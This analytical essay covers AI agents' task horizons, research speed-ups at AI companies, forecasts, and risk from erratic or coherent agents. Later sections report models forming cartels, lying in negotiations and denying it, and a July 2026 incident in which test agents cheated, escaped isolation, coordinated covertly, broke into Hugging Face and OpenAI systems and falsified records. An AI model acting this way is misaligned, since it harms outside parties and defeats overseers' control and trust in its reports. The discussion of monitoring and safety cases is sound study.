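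Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* (2026) reports that, over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute the claim, but it does show that the AI intern is some way from a remote worker whom a manager could leave alone for a week.

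OpenAI published more detailed figures on 18 November. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks monitoring a training run, 35% of tasks launching one, and 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train.

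A researcher's job includes most of these kinds of work. If the successes were independent, an agent would both launch a training run and monitor it without help only 28% of the time. An agent that excels at monitoring can therefore be useful to researchers long before it can replace them.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain all of the rise in the success rate. Such changes could have raised the rate if researchers learned what agents do well, or lowered it if they trusted agents with harder work. OpenAI also judged its own models and has an interest in the result, although it published many figures that show the models' weaknesses.

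TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Researchers still value agents highly. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). In a larger survey, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but taken literally, the answer implies that six people with agents could do at least as much as ten without them, a gain of about 67% per person.

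### Horizons measured on companies' real work

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) uses such company data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents do at work. Google DeepMind published a chart similar to OpenAI's, covering a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. From the two companies' data, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Converting benchmark scores into METR's time horizons gives roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. By his estimate, the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of real tasks agents could complete by a factor of more than 100.

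Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to it. Naam notes that METR thought an expert in the field might work up to ten times as fast, so a one-hour task on METR's scale might take an OpenAI researcher six minutes. If the full factor of ten applied, the unexplained gap would shrink to a factor of about three for OpenAI and four for Google. Naam also acknowledges that the scenario uses METR's definition of task length and includes a warning that real work might differ from it.

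The forecasters' best reply is that exponential growth closes even large gaps quickly. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam accepts the arithmetic but disputes the rate, because he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. If we assume the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, METR's formula for success at a given length has only one solution for each month.

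| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not far behind the benchmark trend. The implied 80% horizon hardly changed, because the success rate now falls more gradually as tasks get longer. Naam and the forecasters may therefore disagree partly because they look at different success rates. The 50% horizon matters a great deal to a researcher who supervises an agent and can discard its failures, but an employer who wants to leave the agent unsupervised needs a success rate of 80% or more.

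The 80% figures are much less certain than the 50% figures because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would barely change. OpenAI's success rates on short tasks would give a better estimate of the 80% horizon than a fitted curve.

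Changes in what researchers delegate could also distort the comparison. If they gave the October agents vaguer or harder requests than the March agents, the table understates progress.

### Faster research without a drop-in worker

METR's study of Anthropic shows that agents can have a large effect even if they need supervision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work inside the company, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

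METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

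METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that without AI the company would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, not working autonomously, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

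The estimate depends on several choices. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the index give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. The index consists of tasks that a computer can easily check, and METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader, less well-defined work.

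Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic kept the majority of what METR had found most informative out of the public version, and METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgment more than is ideal. In The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), McCandlish accepts this criticism but says publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap.

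In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model reported a much larger effect on their own work, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's. If AI made 55% of a company's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company would work only about twice as fast, and the unchanged part would take up about 90% of everybody's time. The company would have changed enormously, but it would still need the people doing the unchanged part.

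Kokotajlo's group updated its forecast after METR's study, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The group says that if METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. It now expects an AI that outperforms people at AI research to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and puts the chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, had previously put his median date for a superhuman AI researcher at about 2030.

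This is a very large update for a study whose most important evidence is secret and whose public measure covers well-specified tasks. The forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher to find ways to remove agents' remaining weaknesses, so they do not need agents to become good at each office job separately. Their forecast depends mainly on whether AI can take over choosing research directions, which OpenAI's researchers still largely do themselves. Infobae reports that the researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, but that some worked out ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

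### Adoption and a scorecard

Outside the AI companies, firms are adopting agents faster than they are profiting from them. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their earnings stayed at 37%. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta develops its own models, has said that agents advanced more slowly than he expected. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published by Faster, Please! in May 2026, suggested that record time horizons alone would not persuade American companies to hand over control.

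The table grades the forecasts as of late November 2026.

| Forecast | Claim | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Something like a drop-in remote worker, able to do an AI researcher's work, by 2027 | Open. Agents do many of a researcher's tasks, but people choose the work and rescue many of the longer attempts |
| Altman, January 2025 | First agents may join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Mostly wrong for 2025. Agents became important tools for programmers, but not colleagues whom a manager could leave alone |
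| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Gradual improvement to 2026, then a large speed-up of AI research in 2027 and superintelligence by early 2028 | Right about 2025 and 2026. Research may have sped up early, but agents handle much shorter real tasks than the scenario assumed. The rest is open |
| Patel, June 2025 | Agents' failure to learn on the job will hold them back for years | Largely right so far. Agents in simulated and real shops kept repeating mistakes, though good records helped. His dates are still open |
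| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents that can work like an employee will take about a decade | Too early to grade. Coding agents improved faster than his tone suggested |

Altman's is the only forecast whose deadline has passed. The optimists have been more accurate about the pace of research than about the kind of agent that would produce it. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both predicted agents that work alone on long projects, but companies so far have something closer to many assistants, each working on a short task for a researcher who checks the results.

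### From a week-long task to a job

Many forecasts infer that because recent models can complete some tasks that take a person a week, and a year of work is about 50 such weeks, a model should soon be able to do a year's work. The claim about week-long tasks is weaker than it sounds, because most quoted task lengths refer to a 50% success rate, which Marcus calls a low bar in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026).

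Even a high success rate on week-long tasks would not show that an agent could do a job for a year, because a year's work is not 50 separate week-long tasks. Few of a payroll clerk's tasks take longer than a day, but she has to remember in June that an employee's contract changes that month, question an overtime claim that doesn't fit what she knows of his shifts, and correct an error from April before it reaches the annual tax return. A long time horizon is neither sufficient nor necessary for such a job. An agent that could complete a difficult week-long software project might still miss all three of these things, and one with a one-day horizon might manage them if it kept good records and checked them.

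The strongest reply is that this is true but matters little, because employers rarely use a machine to do a job the way the worker did it. An employer could split payroll into hundreds of small tasks, have software start a fresh agent for each, store every contract date in a database that triggers the next task, and send anything unusual to a person. No agent would have to work for more than an hour. If one person could then handle the exceptions for what used to be five clerks, four jobs would disappear even though no agent had done any of those jobs in full.

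OpenAI's research division already works somewhat like this. By October, its agents ran for a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, and at busy times two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. A researcher who directs several agents doesn't need any of them to stay coherent for a month, because she supplies the continuity. The 16 agents that built the compiler in two weeks relied on files and tests for continuity. These cases make it hard to argue that weak sustained competence will protect jobs in general.

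The reply is weaker when the hard part is identifying the tasks and how they connect. In OpenAI's data, agents seldom did this kind of high-level planning. It makes up most of a manager's job, so splitting that job into tasks would mostly remove the easy parts. Even if a system had handled every order perfectly, the Stockholm café might not have learned that customers were leaving without lunch.

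Redesign also takes time, which weakens the forecast of a sudden economic effect. Aschenbrenner expected rapid change because a drop-in worker would spare firms from reorganizing. If firms have to rewrite procedures, build databases and decide who handles exceptions, agents will spread only as fast as firms can do that work, even if the models improve much faster. McKinsey found more firms scaling agents but no more of them reporting an effect on earnings. One would expect this early in such a process, but also if the agents were not very useful.

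Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote Princeton's reliability study, argued in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work. He takes recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) seriously, but expects jobs to change radically and people to adapt by building skills that complement AI. His conclusion depends on people keeping the parts of a job that agents do badly. If agents learn to divide up work, notice what is missing and remember what they learned, firms will have much less need to redesign jobs around them, and the forecast of a drop-in worker could still come true, only later than the optimists said.

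## Risk from agents that are able but erratic

An agent that does difficult work well one day and fails at it a few days later could be safer than a steady one, or more dangerous. It could be safer because serious harm usually takes time. An agent that tried to steal money or take over computers for purposes of its own would have to gain access, avoid detection and follow the same plan for weeks. The agent that gave up on its simulated shop on day 104 would probably give up on that plan too. An erratic agent could be more dangerous because people give able agents access to important systems, where an hour of errors is enough to cause serious harm. When the agent running Anthropic's office shop claimed to wear a blazer, it only confused a few customers. The same lapse could do far more damage in an agent that controls a power station.

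The protective argument draws heavily on Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who now works at Anthropic. He pointed out that people who fear an AI relentlessly pursuing the wrong goal assume it would be "supercoherent". Humans are the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they contradict themselves, undermine their own plans and change their goals. He called them a "hot mess" and suggested intelligent machines might be one too.

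### How much protection a short half-life gives

Suppose a harmful plan takes 30 days, and an agent has the same chance of losing track of the plan each day. The table shows how likely agents with different half-lives are to finish the plan. The last column assumes that 100 agents try separately and nobody stops them.

| Agent's half-life | Chance that one agent finishes | Chance that at least one of 100 finishes |
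|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 5 days | 1.6% | 79% |
| 10 days | 13% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 days | 50% | Over 99.9% |

If agents' coherence has a half-life of two days, their incoherence protects almost completely, even against 100 agents. At ten days, it still stops most single agents but no longer protects against a group of 100. A modest improvement in how long agents stay coherent could therefore remove the protection quite suddenly.

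The calculation also assumes that each agent has to carry out the plan alone. If each session left files for the next, a harmful plan could outlast the agents working on it, as Anthropic's C compiler project did. Many kinds of harm, such as deleting a company's records, take only minutes.

Market pressure also weakens the idea that incoherence makes AI safer. An Alignment Forum reply to Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that incoherent AIs would struggle to take over the world, but would also struggle to compete with more coherent ones for customers. Developers are working hard to remove the incoherence that is supposed to protect people.

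### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the theory into something they could measure. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the researchers. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. The researchers define "error incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always goes wrong in the same way and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

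For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed in each run. Suppose two models each fail one of ten tests per run, so both have an error of 0.1. One always fails the third test, so its error is all bias and its error incoherence is 0. The other fails a test chosen at random each time. Bias accounts for only 0.01 of its error and variance for 0.09, so its error incoherence is 0.9. A wrong goal that the model pursued in every run would produce the first pattern, and accidents would produce the second.

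The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. On all of them, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer-than-median runs with shorter ones on the same question or programming task. Errors were clearly more incoherent in the longer runs, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

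The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were as incoherent as smaller models' errors or more so, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

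Averaging several answers reduced variance, but an agent can't average a payment it has already sent with other attempts. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They say this makes it relatively more important to prevent training from rewarding the wrong thing, because a model could learn to do the wrong thing consistently.

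### Objections to the hot mess account

Much of the criticism concerns the word "incoherence". A critic writing as RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measure describes the mix of a model's errors, not how capable or dangerous the model is. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would score as extremely incoherent but hardly ever make a mistake. One of the researchers replied that this would still be a better position, because a bad goal would be less likely to stay the same across copies of the model and over time. RobertM doubts that, because a model that concealed its aims would look friendly while anyone was measuring it.

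Another of the researchers conceded that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The study compares separate runs and doesn't measure whether an agent's errors are consistent within one run. The protective argument depends on what happens within a run. Ten agents could each choose a different harmful project and work steadily on it for a month, and their behaviour would count as mostly variance even though each agent had kept to its project.

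The greater scatter found in answers from longer runs may come from the questions rather than the models. According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one can. Comparing runs of the same question does not rule this out.

RobertM also objects that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were as coherent as smaller models' or more so. The researchers now describe the relationship as inconsistent in their summary, which fits the data better than the claim that smarter models are less coherent. The effect of length is therefore the stronger result, though it covers models from 2025 on tasks much shorter than a week. It makes accidents a more plausible kind of failure on long work, but the study could not detect a hidden goal because it could only score tasks with a known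 right answer.

### Rare failures in a large fleet

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents all day, and each has one serious failure per 10,000 days of work. The company would see three serious failures a day, or about 1,100 a year, while a customer with one agent would wait 27 years, on average, to see one. If a better model failed a tenth as often, the company would still see about two a week. If it then ran ten times as many agents, it would be back to three a day.

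A developer is unlikely to find such a failure before release. If it tests the agent for 300 days' worth of work, it has about a 3% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 days. Even 300 clean one-day runs would show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1% per day, which could still mean up to 300 failures a day across the fleet. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean days, including some from long runs, since the failure rate may change over months.

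Failures in a fleet of agents may also be correlated, because a misleading web page that fools one copy of a model will probably fool many others. An average of three failures a day could mean a thousand failures in one afternoon and almost none during the rest of the year, which would be much harder to contain than three every day.

### Misconduct without a breakdown

The protective argument would be more convincing if agents with bad intentions regularly broke down. Results from Vending-Bench Arena suggest that the leading models no longer do. In this benchmark, several agents run competing vending machines at one location and can email, trade with and pay each other. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organized a price cartel, deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. The denial might have been a lie or a memory failure, but the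 agent was still running its business competently.

Some of its successors behaved similarly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 made up a lower quote from a rival supplier while negotiating and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. The model was the only one of three in the Arena to propose fixing prices, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations.

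In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year. Vending Times (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Cheating did not clearly help the models make more money. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000.

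Most of these acts needed little persistence. An agent can give a false quote in one email, and it can lie again the next day even if it has forgotten the first lie. The cartels did require some persistence, and the agents were rather bad at keeping them going. Incoherence might therefore protect people from an elaborate conspiracy but not from an agent that cheats whenever it sees a chance.

A steadier agent doesn't have to behave worse. In an earlier Arena round, GPT-5.5 earned more than Claude Opus 4.7 and refunded every customer with a faulty item, while Claude Opus 4.7 refunded none, though GPT-5.5 did join price cartels. Claude Opus 4.8 is harder to interpret, since it behaved better than earlier Claude models but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* suggests that its long reasoning led to more than twice as many compactions, so it forgot more. Comparing its conduct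 with that at lower reasoning effort, where it remembered and earned more, would help show whether it behaved better because of its training or its poor memory.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' cybersecurity skills. It had reduced their usual safeguards to see what they could do, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some tasks had no solution. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for each other and reach the internet, and they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

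METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They started the main message board on 8 July, and the attack began in earnest on 11 July. Activity on the board had mostly died down by the end of 13 July, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until an alert on 19 July led staff to investigate.

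The agents were trying to pass the test. They had quickly found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so days of work by hundreds of agents didn't improve their scores. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

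OpenAI blames four patterns of behavior: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Training had rewarded some similar cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Neither argument about erratic agents fully fits this case. Hundreds of agents pursued the same kind of goal for days, so the attack was not an accident by one confused agent. But the individual agents were not especially steady. They got in each other's way, and some refused to take part. One recognized that attacking a real company was wrong and paused, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Continuity came mainly from the message board, where agents could record findings and pass work to successors. A single agent's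 half-life is therefore a poor guide to how long such a group can last.

In Hägele and colleagues' terms, the agents shared a consistent bias towards passing the test by any means, but varied in how far they would go. Testing each agent in isolation would have missed much of the danger. Probably fewer than 4% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined the attack, but more than half of those that used the message board did.

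The evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they say these agents were often unreliable. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it had ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions. The incident therefore doesn't show how often agents in ordinary use would do the same. But even with a hundredfold reduction, the imaginary fleet would still have about one failure a month, compared with three a day before.

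### What changes as agents last longer

Some accidents should become rarer as agents stay competent for longer. An agent that remembers its orders won't buy the same stock twice, and one that keeps track of its work is less likely to invent a conversation with a supplier. The total number of accidents could still rise, because owners will give such an agent more work and watch it less. If the failure rate fell to a fifth and the workload grew twentyfold, there would be four times as many failures.

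The danger from sustained misconduct grows, since agents would complete plans that now fail. The danger from people who deliberately use agents to do harm also grows, because they supply the goal themselves and mostly need an agent that will keep working towards it.

Persistence is only one part of sustained competence. An agent running a simulated shop shouldn't quit early, but OpenAI needed agents that would stop once a task turned out to be impossible. An agent that gains persistence faster than it learns to recognize its mistakes will spend longer doing the wrong thing. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop safely when a task is broken, distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents and stay within their permissions on long tasks.

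### What developers would have to show

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence that its models would behave. Such a pause is most useful if the developer says what would end it. Some of OpenAI's conditions are specific. It now requires automatic monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

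OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident, so this may overstate how well the monitors would catch a different kind of misconduct. Developers also have to protect the records that monitors read. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified small parts of the record, in what looked like tests.

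Under staged autonomy, each increase in an agent's freedom should depend on evidence from conditions like those the agent will face next. A developer that wants to run agents for months should first run a limited number for that long, with people able to stop them. If the agents will share files or messages, the developer should test them together. Isolated runs lasting an afternoon would not have revealed what happened in July.

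A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer could argue that its agents are too incoherent to carry out a harmful plan. That argument was reasonable for the models that broke down over a late delivery, but it weakens as agents stay coherent for longer, and it has to hold for groups of agents as well as single ones. Once it fails, the developer has to show that its agents won't attempt serious harm, or that its safeguards will catch them in time. Evidence about an agent's intentions is hard to collect from short tests, so the safety case will probably have to rely heavily on safeguards.

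Outsiders can't verify such an argument from published summaries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need permission to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. For deeper investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining to see whether the behaviour changes.
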